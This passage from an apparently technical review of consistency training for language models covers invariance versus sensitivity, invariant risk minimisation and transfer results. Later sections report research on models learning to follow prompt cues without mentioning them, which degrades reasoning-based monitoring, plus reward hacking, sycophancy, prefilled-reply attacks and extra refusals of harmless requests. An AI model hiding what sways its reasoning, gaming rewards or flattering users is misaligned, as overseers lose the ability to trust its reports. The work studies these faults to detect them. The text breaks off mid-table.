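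Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much an accurate image classifier can ignore. They built a network that could run backwards and was about as accurate as standard ones. Only some of its output numbers determined the category scores. They combined those numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as the first. A similar attack worked on a standard network.

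They trace this to the cross-entropy loss. With $y$ for the correct label, $z_s$ for the scores and $z_n$ for the ignored numbers, the information that an image $x$ carries about its label splits into

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$$

Training raises the first part but doesn't require the second to be zero. Once one clue predicts the label well enough on the training data, the model gains little by using another. To fix this, Jacobsen and colleagues train a second classifier on $z_n$ and penalise the network whenever that classifier succeeds.

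### When the set of variants is too broad

Training for invariance can make a model less sensitive to real differences. An image classifier can err by changing its prediction when the correct label stays the same, or by keeping its prediction when the correct label changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) concludes that there is a fundamental trade-off between these two errors. This result suggests a mechanism but doesn't show how often it affects language models.

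The mechanism is easy to reproduce with text. Suppose a developer wants robustness to typing errors and treats any two prompts that differ in one character as variants. This works for most misspellings, but it also makes "Can someone aged 18 vote in Australia?" a variant of the same question about someone aged 17, even though the correct answer changes from yes to no.

Changing at most two digits turns any age from 10 to 99 into any other, so a model that satisfies the loss completely must give the same answer for all 90 ages. If it always answers yes, it has perfect agreement and is right for 82 of the 90 ages, or 91%. But the correct answer differs in 80 of the 765 pairs of ages that differ in one digit. A model that is always right therefore gives matching answers on only 90% of the pairs, and a test of agreement alone would rank it below the model that ignores age. A different distance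 measure wouldn't fix this, because the problem is in the set of variants.

### Whether classes stay apart after training

Hejabi and colleagues checked whether Flip-Flop Consistency had caused a collapse in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each item, they took the last layer's state just before the answer and averaged it over all templates. They grouped items with the same correct label into classes, then measured the average cosine distance from each item to its class mean (within-class) and between the means of different classes (between-class).

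| Dataset | Within-class distance | Between-class distance |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.022 → 0.018 | 0.028 → 0.032 |
| ANLI R1 | 0.017 → 0.014 | 0.026 → 0.027 |
| ANLI R3 | 0.022 → 0.014 | 0.016 → 0.017 |
| CB | 0.014 → 0.010 | 0.018 → 0.015 |
| WiC | 0.005 → 0.005 | 0.002 → 0.002 |
| COPA | 0.032 → 0.063 | 0.004 → 0.005 |
| StoryCloze | 0.032 → 0.081 | 0.004 → 0.005 |

On RTE and all three parts of ANLI, items with the same label moved closer together while the classes stayed apart. Hejabi and colleagues limit their conclusion to these datasets. On CB, which is the same kind of task, the classes did move closer together, but by a somewhat smaller proportion than the items within each class. On WiC, where the model nearly always answered "no" before training, neither distance changed, so the method left that fault in place.

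The rise in within-class distance on COPA and StoryCloze is probably harmless, because the label gives only the position of the correct option and items with the same label needn't have anything else in common. Different questions moved apart while the wordings of each question moved together, which is the opposite of a collapse. HellaSwag and WinoGrande showed the same pattern.

These distances concern only the labels. Two RTE items with the same label could differ in a number or a unit, and the distances wouldn't show whether the model still represents that difference. F1 also rose on RTE and ANLI, and a model that gets better at telling labels apart should keep their states apart.

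### Pairs that should get different answers

A minimal pair, two prompts that differ very little but have different correct answers, is more informative. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) built 1,400 groups of sentences that combine such changes with paraphrases. One group starts from a question about the official language of France. A paraphrase asks which language holds official status there, and another question keeps most of the original words but asks for the national currency.

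Some changes of meaning are harder to detect in a model's state than others. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) looked for directions in the hidden state that respond more to changes of meaning than to paraphrases, and tested them on 210 pairs. In one pair, a request to describe how cats hunt became a request to describe how they sleep. The directions separated changes of meaning from paraphrases overall, but less well when the edit swapped one entity for another.

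*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that paraphrases sometimes shifted a model's internal geometry more than changes of meaning did, although its edits mixed changes of content with changes of wording. In Deng's test on sentences that share nearly all their words, distance between states was also a poor guide to meaning. A loss that shrinks the large differences due to wording could therefore easily erase smaller differences that reflect meaning.

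To find out whether consistency training makes a model lose a real distinction, a researcher has to run the same pairs of prompts through the model before and after training. Chua and colleagues came close to this when they tested BCT on tasks where the correct response is to repeat a user's mistake, and found that it lowered accuracy. Lower mathematics scores and extra refusals of harmless requests are also signs of damage, but they don't show that the model has lost a particular distinction.

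### Steady answers without the X-ray

A model that answers questions about images can be consistent across paraphrases because it hardly uses the image. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested this with 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 paraphrases. The flip rate, or how often rewording changes an answer between yes and no, ranged from 3% to 37% across nine models. The paper also tested three models with the X-ray replaced by a plain grey image or another patient's X-ray.

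| Measure | MedGemma-4B | MedGemma-27B | CheXagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer flips after rewording | 18.2% | 9.4% | 28.1% |
| Same answer with a grey image | 66.4% | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Different answer with another patient's X-ray | 30.8% | 19.6% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B changed its answers about half as often as MedGemma-4B, but in 85% of cases it gave the same answer without the X-ray. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that some of its consistency comes from the text alone. CheXagent doesn't fit a simple trade-off between consistency and reliance on the image, because it changed its answers most often yet depended on the image less than MedGemma-4B.

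The contrast between the two MedGemma models may not be reliable either. It is based on 2,499 questions about whether a finding is present, all from one Boston hospital, but the final benchmark has only 956 such questions from there, so the test seems to use an earlier version of the data. Another language model removed faulty paraphrases before the final version. In that version, the order is reversed on the hospital's images, and the smaller model has the lower flip rate, at 6.7% compared with 10.6% for the larger. Those figures cover more types of question and count each paraphrase separately, which may explain part of the change. Some of the removed paraphrases may also have had different correct answers from the original questions, in which case the smaller model was right to change its answer.

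The image tests also need a baseline for how often the correct answer changes. If 10% of patients have a given condition, the correct answer differs between two random patients only 18% of the time, so even a perfect model would rarely change its answer.

Better evidence comes from changing one model. Sadanandan and Behzadan switched off a feature in layer 17 of MedGemma-4B that responds to formal phrasing. The flip rate fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, while the share of answers that changed with another patient's X-ray rose from 30.8% to 32.4%. A model can therefore become more consistent without relying less on the image. But accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%, so some correct answers became wrong.

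The fine-tuned models show that a low flip rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. A version of MedGemma-4B with adapters in all 34 layers had the lowest flip rate on the Boston images, 3.3%, but its accuracy on images from a Spanish hospital was 40.0%, compared with 59.0% for the original model and 82.1% for a version with adapters only in layers 15 to 19.

### Scoring invariance and sensitivity together

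A paired test needs three prompts per item: a reference prompt $x$ with correct answer $y$, a paraphrase $x'$, and a contrast $x^\dagger$ with a different correct answer $y^\dagger$. If $f$ is the model's answer, the three scores are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{invariance} &= P\big[f(x) = f(x')\big]\\
\text{sensitivity} &= P\big[f(x) \neq f(x^\dagger)\big]\\
\text{joint accuracy} &= P\big[f(x) = f(x') = y \ \text{ and } \ f(x^\dagger) = y^\dagger\big]
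\end{aligned}$$

Here are four imaginary models, with a question about Australia's largest city as the contrast:

| Capital? | Capital, reworded? | Largest city? | Invariant | Sensitive | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Sydney | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Yes | No | No |
| Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes | No |
| Sydney | Sydney | Canberra | Yes | Yes | No |

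The last model passes on invariance and sensitivity but gets every answer wrong, so the test needs joint accuracy as well.

*Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data* (2026) uses a similar rule for models that grade the sensitivity of health information. It counts a minimal pair as correct only if both members get the right grade, and it scores consistency across paraphrases separately. This scoring responds to earlier experiments in which the system performed fairly well overall but sometimes gave a Level 5 grade to diseases that the text described as uncertain or ruled out.

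The same idea works for continuous scores. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that rate how well a caption fits an image. It measures how much the rating changes when the caption is paraphrased, and how far it drops when the caption has the wrong object, colour or number. A model that rates every caption equally has no error on paraphrases, but it also doesn't lower its rating for wrong captions. Halving all the ratings would halve both measures, which could look like a gain in invariance. The paper also reports how often the right caption outscores the wrong one, which rescaling doesn't affect.

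Evaluators should run the same items through the model before and after consistency training. If sampling is on, they should run each item twice at each stage to measure the noise. The contrast prompt, which changes the meaning, should change about as many words as the paraphrase, so that the size of the edit doesn't distinguish the two. Changes to negations, numbers, units and names need separate scores, because a model that has lost sensitivity to only one of them can still have a high average.

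## Transfer to kinds of variation not seen in training

A developer can train on only some of the variants that users will write, so the training has to carry over to the rest. How far it carries can be tested in four ways, listed here from easiest to hardest for a model trained to ignore a user's wrong guess:

| Test | Seen in training | Used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| New wording of a trained kind | "I think it's Sydney" | "My money's on Sydney" |
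| New dataset | Guesses added to geography questions | Guesses added to medical questions |
| New kind of variation | Guesses | Typing errors or an unfamiliar layout |
| New behaviour | Not following a wrong guess | Refusing a disguised harmful request |

A good result on one test is weak evidence about the harder ones.

### Learning what stays the same

Domain generalisation research studies how to train a model on data from several sources, called environments, so that it also works in a new one. Most of this research concerns image classifiers. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. In its training pictures, most cows stand on grass and most camels in deserts, so it learns to classify the background and then fails on a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in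 another's, the difference is evidence that the background is unreliable, but that evidence is lost when all the pictures are mixed together.

Invariant risk minimisation uses the differences between environments. Let $\Phi$ turn an input into a representation, let $w$ be a classifier that reads the representation, and let $R^e$ be the average loss in environment $e$. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

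so one classifier has to be the best possible in every environment at once. This is hard to compute, so in practice $\Phi$ produces the prediction itself, $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1, and the loss is

$$\sum_e \Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The second term is zero only if making the model's scores larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in any environment.

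Suppose users suggest answers to yes-or-no questions, and their suggestions are right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. A model that uses only the question can answer correctly 75% of the time in both. One model always gives the suggested answer a probability of 0.85. Another ignores the suggestion and gives its own answer a probability of 0.75.

| | Uses the suggestion | Uses the question |
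|---|---|---|
| Loss in the first environment | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Loss in the second environment | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Total penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ | 0.015 | 0 |
| Accuracy if suggestions are right 10% of the time | 10% | 75% |

Plain training prefers the first model because its total loss is lower. With $\lambda$ above about 19, the second model wins.

Prompt variants used in training should differ in how often a cue, such as a user's guess, is right. If every guess in the training data is wrong, a model can do well by rejecting whatever the user suggests, because the data contains no examples where that shortcut fails.

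### Too few environments, or too similar

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes when the method succeeds. In its model of the data, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and $d_e$ others have a relation that changes between environments. With unlimited data and linear functions, the method finds the ideal predictor if there are more than $d_e$ environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, it relies on the unstable features, and some predictor that uses only these features has a lower training loss than the ideal one.

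Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a worse result when the functions need not be linear. Some predictor nearly satisfies the objective and behaves almost ideally on the training data, but acts like a model trained in the ordinary way once the environment is different enough. If the unstable features' correlation with the label is reversed in that environment, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero.

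A developer should therefore count the ways in which variants differ rather than the number of variants. If prompts could differ only in separators, capitalization, question position and language, and each counted as one dimension, the linear result would require at least five environments. Real prompts differ in far more than four ways. A hundred English templates that all start with the question contain no information about variation in question position or language.

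A predictor can also be stable across the training environments without being useful elsewhere. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting in which invariant risk minimization selects an invariant predictor that generalises worse. It also points out that a predictor that is invariant over all possible data may not look invariant on a finite sample.

### Plain training is hard to beat

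*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared plain training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, each on all but one of a dataset's environments, and tested each network on the environment left out. When they chose settings using data from the training environments, average accuracy was 67.0% for plain training, 66.0% for invariant risk minimisation and 67.2% for the best specialised method. No method beat plain training by more than one point on average under any of their three ways of choosing settings.

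Invariant risk minimisation had a large advantage over plain training on one dataset, where the colour of a handwritten digit is a misleading clue to its label, but only when the settings were tuned on the test environment. It then scored 70.2%, against 58.5% for plain training. A developer who doesn't know what users will write can't tune on their prompts in this way. The scores were 51.8% and 52.0% when the settings were chosen using validation data from the training environments, and 36.3% and 34.2% when they were chosen by holding out one training environment at a time.

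Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit part of plain training's strength to random crops, flips and colour changes in the training images. They call these changes "feature removal" because each one makes the model less dependent on what it alters. The equivalent for prompts is ordinary fine-tuning on varied wordings with correct answers, and any consistency loss should have to beat it on the same variants. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's comparison on language models, ordinary training on varied templates also mostly matched or beat an explicit penalty. The image results are from 2020, so newer methods may do better.

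### Matching groups of prompts with different answers

Some methods make the representations in two environments similar as a whole, without pairing individual examples. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this causes errors when the labels have different frequencies. Let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ be the error rates in the two environments, and let $d_Y$ and $d_Z$ be the distances between their label distributions and between their representation distributions, each the square root of a Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits. If $d_Y \ge d_Z$, then

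$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,(d_Y-d_Z)^2$$

Suppose a model should refuse 90% of role-play prompts and 10% of plain ones, and training gives both groups' representations the same distribution. The bound implies that the two error rates add up to at least 0.27, but a simpler argument shows that they add up to at least 0.8. Because the distributions match, the model must refuse the same share of both groups. If it refuses half of each group, it is wrong on at least 40% of each, and no other share gives a lower total.

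Zhao and colleagues saw a similar decline in practice when they aligned sets of digit images with different label frequencies. Test accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell, while accuracy on the labelled source data kept rising. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods of this type are "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ.

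Equal label frequencies don't guarantee success either. For example, one set could contain the numbers from −1 to 0, with label 1 on the upper half, and another the numbers from 1 to 2, with label 1 on the lower half. A rule that gives label 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 is always right. But if a representation shifts both sets onto the range from 0 to 1, every point has opposite labels in the two sets, so the two error rates of any rule based on that representation add up to 1.

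Training should match each prompt with its own variant rather than match one collection of prompts with another. If pairs aren't available, each response should at least be the right one for the same share of prompts in both collections.

### Where the analogy breaks

Most consistency methods already use pairs. Pairing each reference prompt with one cued version that has the same correct response makes the label frequencies equal across reference and cued prompts, so the lower bound is zero. If the pairs are valid, the bound therefore does not count against ACT or BCT.

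Prompt pairs also show directly which difference the model should ignore, whereas invariant risk minimisation infers this from how well each feature predicts the label. Consistency training may therefore need fewer environments than Rosenfeld and colleagues calculated. But many consistency methods lack the correct labels available in their setting, so the loss in those methods does not favour features that lead to the right answer.

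Another difference is that a large language model has already been pretrained on a great deal of misspelt, badly formatted and multilingual text, so it might apply what it learns about one kind of variation to another. The theory doesn't rule this out, because outside the linear case it shows that predictors that fail to transfer can exist, not that training usually finds them. Only experiments can show how often language models transfer what they learn in this way.

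### New wordings and new datasets

Hejabi and colleagues tested Flip-Flop Consistency on templates held out from training, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On RTE, they trained with five templates and tested on the other five. On each of the three parts of ANLI, they held out five templates and trained with five or ten others. F1 and agreement on the held-out templates generally improved, most clearly on the first part of ANLI, although scores on the third part dipped slightly with ten training templates. They also report results for a model trained on all fifteen ANLI templates, including the five used for testing. This is the easiest of the four tests because all the templates come from one public collection.

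In experiments by Gautam and colleagues, BCT transferred well within one kind of cue. After BCT on facts about Hitler alone, the model no longer answered as the figures described in its prompt, including 43 who were not in the BCT training data. Training on facts about Gandhi worked equally well, so the model seems to have learned to ignore biographical cues in general.

BCT has also been tested on a cue created by earlier training. In inoculation prompting, a developer fine-tunes a model on harmful data under a system prompt that describes the bad behaviour, so that the behaviour appears mostly when that prompt is present. With the prompt restored, three models gave misaligned answers 29% to 40% of the time. BCT on at most 200 pairs reduced this to near zero, while the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning reduced it only partly. The result held for paraphrases of the system prompt and for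 indirect prompts that never named the behaviour. In models trained on dangerous sports advice, no such prompt produced more than 3% misaligned answers. In models trained on two other datasets, the one notable exception was a blunt instruction to be malicious.

For the test on new datasets, Hejabi and colleagues trained on each of eight datasets and tested on the other ten, giving 80 pairs.

| Measure | Average change | Pairs that improved |
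|---|---|---|
| Mean F1 | +7.6 points | 74 of 80 |
| Observed agreement | +7.5 points | 64 of 80 |
| Standard deviation of F1 across templates | −2.9 points | 66 of 80 |

When the model was trained and tested on the same dataset, F1 rose by 8.9 points and agreement by 11.6. Transfer therefore kept most of the F1 gain and about two-thirds of the agreement gain, though the averages cover different mixes of datasets.

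These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. They leave out CB, WSC and WiC as training sets because the method had worked badly on them. The 80 pairs also come from only eight trained models, and some pairs consist of closely related datasets, such as two parts of ANLI.

It is also unclear how much of the transfer has to do with wording. Training on COPA's 300 examples raised F1 by an average of 11.8 points on the other datasets and by 9.1 points on COPA itself. Training on 10,000 HellaSwag examples raised F1 by 35 points on HellaSwag's own test but by only 2.8 elsewhere. COPA scores were already high, which left less room for improvement, but the pattern would also fit a general effect of fine-tuning, such as a weaker preference for one label. The gains were measured against the original model, not against one that had ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

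### From paraphrases to typing errors and other languages

There is less evidence on new kinds of variation, and it is mixed. Yan and colleagues' contrastive training used only paraphrases, yet it raised accuracy more on prompts with misspelt or replaced words than on paraphrases. BCT on users' suggestions reduced the effect of eight other cues by 29% relative to its control, but did not make answers to paraphrases more consistent.

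Hejabi and colleagues did not test typing errors, heavy formatting noise or other languages, and they list these gaps among their limitations. They say Yan and colleagues' test variants include multilingual paraphrases, but a gain on a mixed set of paraphrases doesn't show how well the method works in any one language.

A better test would hold out each kind of variation in turn. A developer whose training data varies in paraphrase, layout, typing errors and cues would train four models, each without one of these kinds, and measure each model on the kind it lacked. Every model needs a matching control with ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts. This measures transfer, but it isn't necessarily the best way to choose settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that plain training reached an average accuracy of 63.8% when they chose settings by performance on a held-out environment, and 67.0%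 when they used validation data from all the training environments.

### From one behaviour to another

Gautam and colleagues tested three trained versions of Gemma 3 27B, each on the others' tasks. Lower is better in every column. The first column is the remaining effect of a user's suggestion relative to the original model. The third is a judge's average rating, from 0 to 10, of how frustrated the model sounds while a user rejects its answers twenty times. The last is the extra harmful compliance when an attacker writes the start of the reply.

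| Training | Sycophancy | Harmful requests that succeed | Frustration | Attacker starts the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Against sycophancy (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Against disguised harmful requests (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| For calm under rejection (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 (disputed) | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The most striking positive result is that training on disguised harmful requests cut sycophancy from 1.00 to 0.42. BCT on sycophancy itself only cut it to about 0.66 in the same model. But training on harmful requests did not improve results on the table's own test of harmful requests, where the success rate went from 0.49 to 0.51, so the drop in sycophancy probably did not come from learned resistance to disguised requests.

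Ordinary fine-tuning could explain part of these results, and the table has no control for it. In a separate experiment on the same model, fine-tuning on general instructions raised resistance to wrong suggestions from 65% to 74%, more than BCT for calm did (71%). Some of that gain came from the model giving more answers in a readable format. General fine-tuning also lowered frustration from 4.50 to 3.20, so it might explain about a third of the fall to 0.81.

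Three other entries need care:

- The 0.87 contradicts the paper's appendix. The main text interprets it as a rise in successful harmful requests, but the appendix gives the same two figures, 0.49 and 0.87, as the share of harmful requests that the model refused. In that case, training for calm made the model much safer. The appendix seems more likely to be right, because it also reports a control at 0.65 and analyses the difference in detail, but the paper doesn't settle the matter.
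- The 0.04 for sycophancy appears to be on the wrong scale. Elsewhere the paper gives the effect as 26.7 points before this training and 3.9 after, which is a ratio of 0.15.
- The 0.52 in the last column may belong to another model. On a different set of prompts, the paper lists 52% for Llama 3.1 8B and 36% for Gemma 3 27B. If the true starting point here is near 0.36, the apparent gains in this column nearly disappear.

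### Whether the tasks need the same correction

According to Gautam and colleagues, the pattern arises because training transfers when two tasks need the same correction and backfires when they need opposite ones. They use the disputed 0.87 as an example of the second case, arguing that a model that learns to stay calm and keep helping may also keep helping with a dangerous request.

The idea has some support in theory. Zhao and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the error in a new environment:

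$$\varepsilon_T\ \le\ \varepsilon_S+d(S,T)+\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S-f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_T|f_S-f_T|\big\}$$

Here $d(S,T)$ is a distance between the two sets of inputs, and $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the correct labelling rules. The last term is large when the same input needs different responses in the two environments. In that case, low error in the second environment is not guaranteed, even if the model learns the first task perfectly and the inputs are very similar.

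A rough model of internal states gives a more specific condition. Let $c_1$ be the shift that training teaches a model to make, and $c_2$ the shift that would take a new cued state to its reference state. Applying $c_1$ changes the squared distance to the reference from $\lVert c_2\rVert^2$ to

$$\lVert c_2-c_1\rVert^2=\lVert c_2\rVert^2-2\,c_1\cdot c_2+\lVert c_1\rVert^2$$

so it brings the state closer only if $2\,c_1\cdot c_2>\lVert c_1\rVert^2$. In the earlier two-number model, suppose training teaches the shift (3, −2). A new cue that needs (2, −1) ends up closer, with the squared distance falling from 5 to 2. One that needs (−3, −2) ends up farther away, with the distance rising from 13 to 36. A shift in exactly the right direction also does harm if it is more than twice as long as needed. Real training doesn't add the same vector to every prompt, so this is only a guide.

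After BCT for calm, arguments for a wrong answer biased the model's responses 14.4 points more than before, which is evidence of harm that doesn't depend on the disputed figure. Gautam and colleagues suggest the model learned to engage politely with alternative views, which is appropriate when a user merely says "try again" but not when the user offers a misleading argument.

They also placed facts about five harmful figures either before or after a question and rated how safe the answers were, from 0 to 100:

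| Position of the facts | Before training | General fine-tuning | BCT for calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 52.6 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| After the question | 77.8 | 67.8 | 48.0 |

BCT made the answers safer when the facts came before the question, but much less safe when the same facts came after it. General fine-tuning accounts for 10 of the 30 points lost. Gautam and colleagues propose that the model treats facts placed after the question as an instruction to play a role and follows it, but they did not test this. A safety evaluation that placed the facts only before the question would not have detected this drop in safety.

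Training against sycophancy raised frustration from 4.50 to 5.91. The method is a more likely cause than sycophancy and frustration needing opposite corrections, because all three hidden-state methods also raised frustration, to between 5.3 and 6.1, when used to train directly for calm. Holding to an answer when a user disagrees also seems compatible with staying calm when a user rejects it.

A developer could check for conflicts before training by recording the average shift from cued to reference states for each task and comparing the shifts. Gautam and colleagues compared directions between training methods on a single task. Making the same comparison across tasks would show whether similar shifts predict good transfer. This check would work only for tasks with a matching reference prompt.

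## How consistency training can hide or entrench faults

Tests of agreement between prompt variants miss some of the harm that consistency training can do, because agreement may rise even when the training hides a fault or makes it more common. A model can learn to stop mentioning a cue that still affects its answers, so people who read its reasoning can't see the influence. And if the model already behaves badly on the reference prompt, training it to behave the same way on every variant can spread the fault.

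### Learning not to mention a cue

BCT trains a model to answer a prompt containing a cue with a response it wrote without the cue, so the target response never mentions the cue. Suppose a user argues that Sydney must be Australia's capital because it is the largest city. Before training, the model writes, "The user makes a good point about size, so the answer is Sydney." The developer hopes that after training it will write, "Parliament sits in Canberra, so the answer is Canberra." But the user's argument might still sway the model without being mentioned, as in "Sydney is the largest city and the main centre of business, so the answer is Sydney."

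A model may learn not to mention an argument in its prompt more easily than it learns to resist it. If the argument changes the model's answer on 30% of the training questions, the target answer differs from the model's own on only those questions. But the target response never mentions the argument, so training discourages mentioning it on every question.

In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) called this obfuscation and tested for it in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. They trained both models on logic and common-sense questions with a single type of cue added, an argument for a wrong answer. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, with six cues from Chua and colleagues' set: the trained cue, a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact about one option,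 a wrong answer in the model's own earlier turn, a misleading black square and wrongly labelled examples.

The model answered each question twice per cue, once with the cue and once without. The switch rate is the share of questions on which the model chose the cued wrong option only when the cue was present. Among those questions, the mention rate is the share of cued responses with any text that would make no sense without the cue. A lower mention rate means the model more often follows a cue without mentioning it.

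BCT substantially lowered the mention rate in both models, for the trained cue and on average across the other five. As a control, Imran and colleagues trained the models the same way on pairs of identical prompts with no cue, and the mention rate stayed close to its original level. The drop therefore comes from the cued pairs and not from fine-tuning in general.

This matters to developers who monitor a model by reading its reasoning. Imran and colleagues single out two uses of this monitoring that would suffer, catching models that behave differently when they recognise a test and defending against instructions hidden in the text a model reads. The loss depends on how much the model disclosed before training. The models in Chua and colleagues' study rarely mentioned a cue they had followed, so BCT had few disclosures to remove. Imran and colleagues expect ACT to remove disclosures too,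 because it pulls the cued state toward one that contains no trace of the cue, but they tested only BCT.

A penalty on the written reasoning itself can have a similar effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that accidentally included such a penalty. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

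### Matching rates instead of responses

Imran and colleagues propose rate matching consistency training (RMCT), which compares only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. The model writes $N$ responses to each prompt. Let $T_i$ be 1 if response $i$ shows the behaviour, such as choosing the cued option, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $p$ be the average of $T_i$ on the cued prompt and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the average on the reference prompt. Each response to the cued prompt earns the reward

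$$r_i = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T_i - p)$$

Reinforcement learning with this reward is meant to shrink the squared gap between the two rates. The first factor gives the size and direction of the gap, and the second shows whether making response $i$ more probable would raise or lower $p$.

Suppose the model chooses the cued option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that follows the cue earns $-(0.40-0.05)(1-0.40) = -0.21$, and one that doesn't earns $-(0.40-0.05)(0-0.40) = +0.14$. The rewards change as the gap closes:

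| Rate with the cue | Reward for following it | Reward for not following it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.21 | +0.14 |
| 10% | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | +0.029 | −0.001 |

Below 5%, following the cue earns a positive reward, so RMCT doesn't teach the model to reject whatever the user suggests.

A response that follows the cue earns −0.21 whether or not it mentions the cue, so the reward puts no direct pressure on mentions, but it can still do so indirectly. Suppose half the responses mention the cue, and 60% of those follow it, compared with 20% of the rest. The overall rate is still 40%, but responses that mention the cue earn −0.07 on average and those that don't earn +0.07. Training could then make mentions rarer even though the reward doesn't depend on them. Imran and colleagues acknowledge this risk for behaviours closely tied to the one being matched, and cite evidence that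 rewards based only on outputs can still make a model's reasoning look safer than it is.

Here is how the two methods compared with the untrained models:

| Measure | BCT, Llama | RMCT, Llama | BCT, gpt-oss | RMCT, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate, trained cue | Fell most | Fell | Fell most | Fell |
| Switch rate, other cues | Fell | Fell equally | No clear change | Fell |
| Mention rate, trained cue | Fell | No clear fall | Fell | Fell |
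| Mention rate, other cues | Fell | No clear fall | Fell | Rose |

RMCT mostly preserved mentions, except that gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue less often. The kind of indirect pressure in the example could explain this. When Imran and colleagues added wrongly labelled examples as a second training cue, RMCT again reduced mentions much less than BCT did. BCT did not reduce gpt-oss-20b's switching across the other cues, mainly because the trained model more often followed one of them, the wrong answer in its own earlier turn.

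The mention rate can fall even when a model conceals nothing. Before training, the models answered only 11% to 13% of the test questions correctly without a cue, so they were often guessing, and some of their switches must have happened by chance. A model has less reason to mention a cue that had no effect. If training removes the switches that the cue caused, chance switches become a larger share of the rest, which can lower the mention rate.

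The results suggest this isn't the main explanation. In gpt-oss-20b, BCT lowered mentions of the other cues without clearly reducing switches. In Llama, both methods reduced switches on those cues by about the same amount, but only BCT lowered mentions. The size of the practical loss is less certain, because the measure counts even indirect references that a monitor who didn't know about the cue would probably miss.

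RMCT reduced switching with as few as 64 questions, whereas BCT needed at least 2,000. But RMCT required 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 responses for 64 questions. BCT used 4,096 training examples, half of them ordinary instructions.

RMCT can also work without a reference prompt. Given several paraphrases, a developer could pull the rate for each one toward the average rate or toward the lowest. Averaging would have the same drawback as in swarm distillation. Imran and colleagues tested only pairs of prompts in which one had a cue and the other didn't.

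### Models that already have the fault

RMCT does not protect against bad reference behaviour. If a model shows a fault on 80% of reference prompts and 60% of cued prompts, a faulty response to the cued prompt earns +0.08 and a good one −0.12. BCT has the same problem when the recorded responses are faulty, and so does Flip-Flop Consistency when the majority label is wrong.

Africa and Mani tested how consistency training affects models with known faults. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four:

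- Reward hacking means gaming a score instead of doing the task, for instance by writing code that works only on the known test cases.
- Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour across many topics after training on a narrow one, in this case risky financial advice.
- A spurious correlation is a misleading shortcut, such as rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
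- Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. The models learned it from about 20 examples in which the user was right and the model agreed.

They then applied one of seven consistency methods and measured the fault again. Two were ACT and a version of BCT that compares probabilities instead of training on a written response. In the other five, the model writes its own training labels:

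- Self-confidence keeps the most probable of three responses.
- Diverse decoding generates three responses in different ways and keeps the one that a separate ranking model prefers.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it stays the same in another format.
- Self-refinement has the model revise a draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its own response and attaches the score to the label.

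The paper reports 602 runs, which includes only 80 for ACT and BCT together. Its results tables list 80 for each, which makes the total 682.

The next table gives the average rate of each fault before consistency training and the change afterwards, in percentage points. Plain self-training is a control that fine-tunes the model on one ordinary response to each prompt.

| Fault | Rate before | Plain self-training | Five label methods | ACT | BCT |
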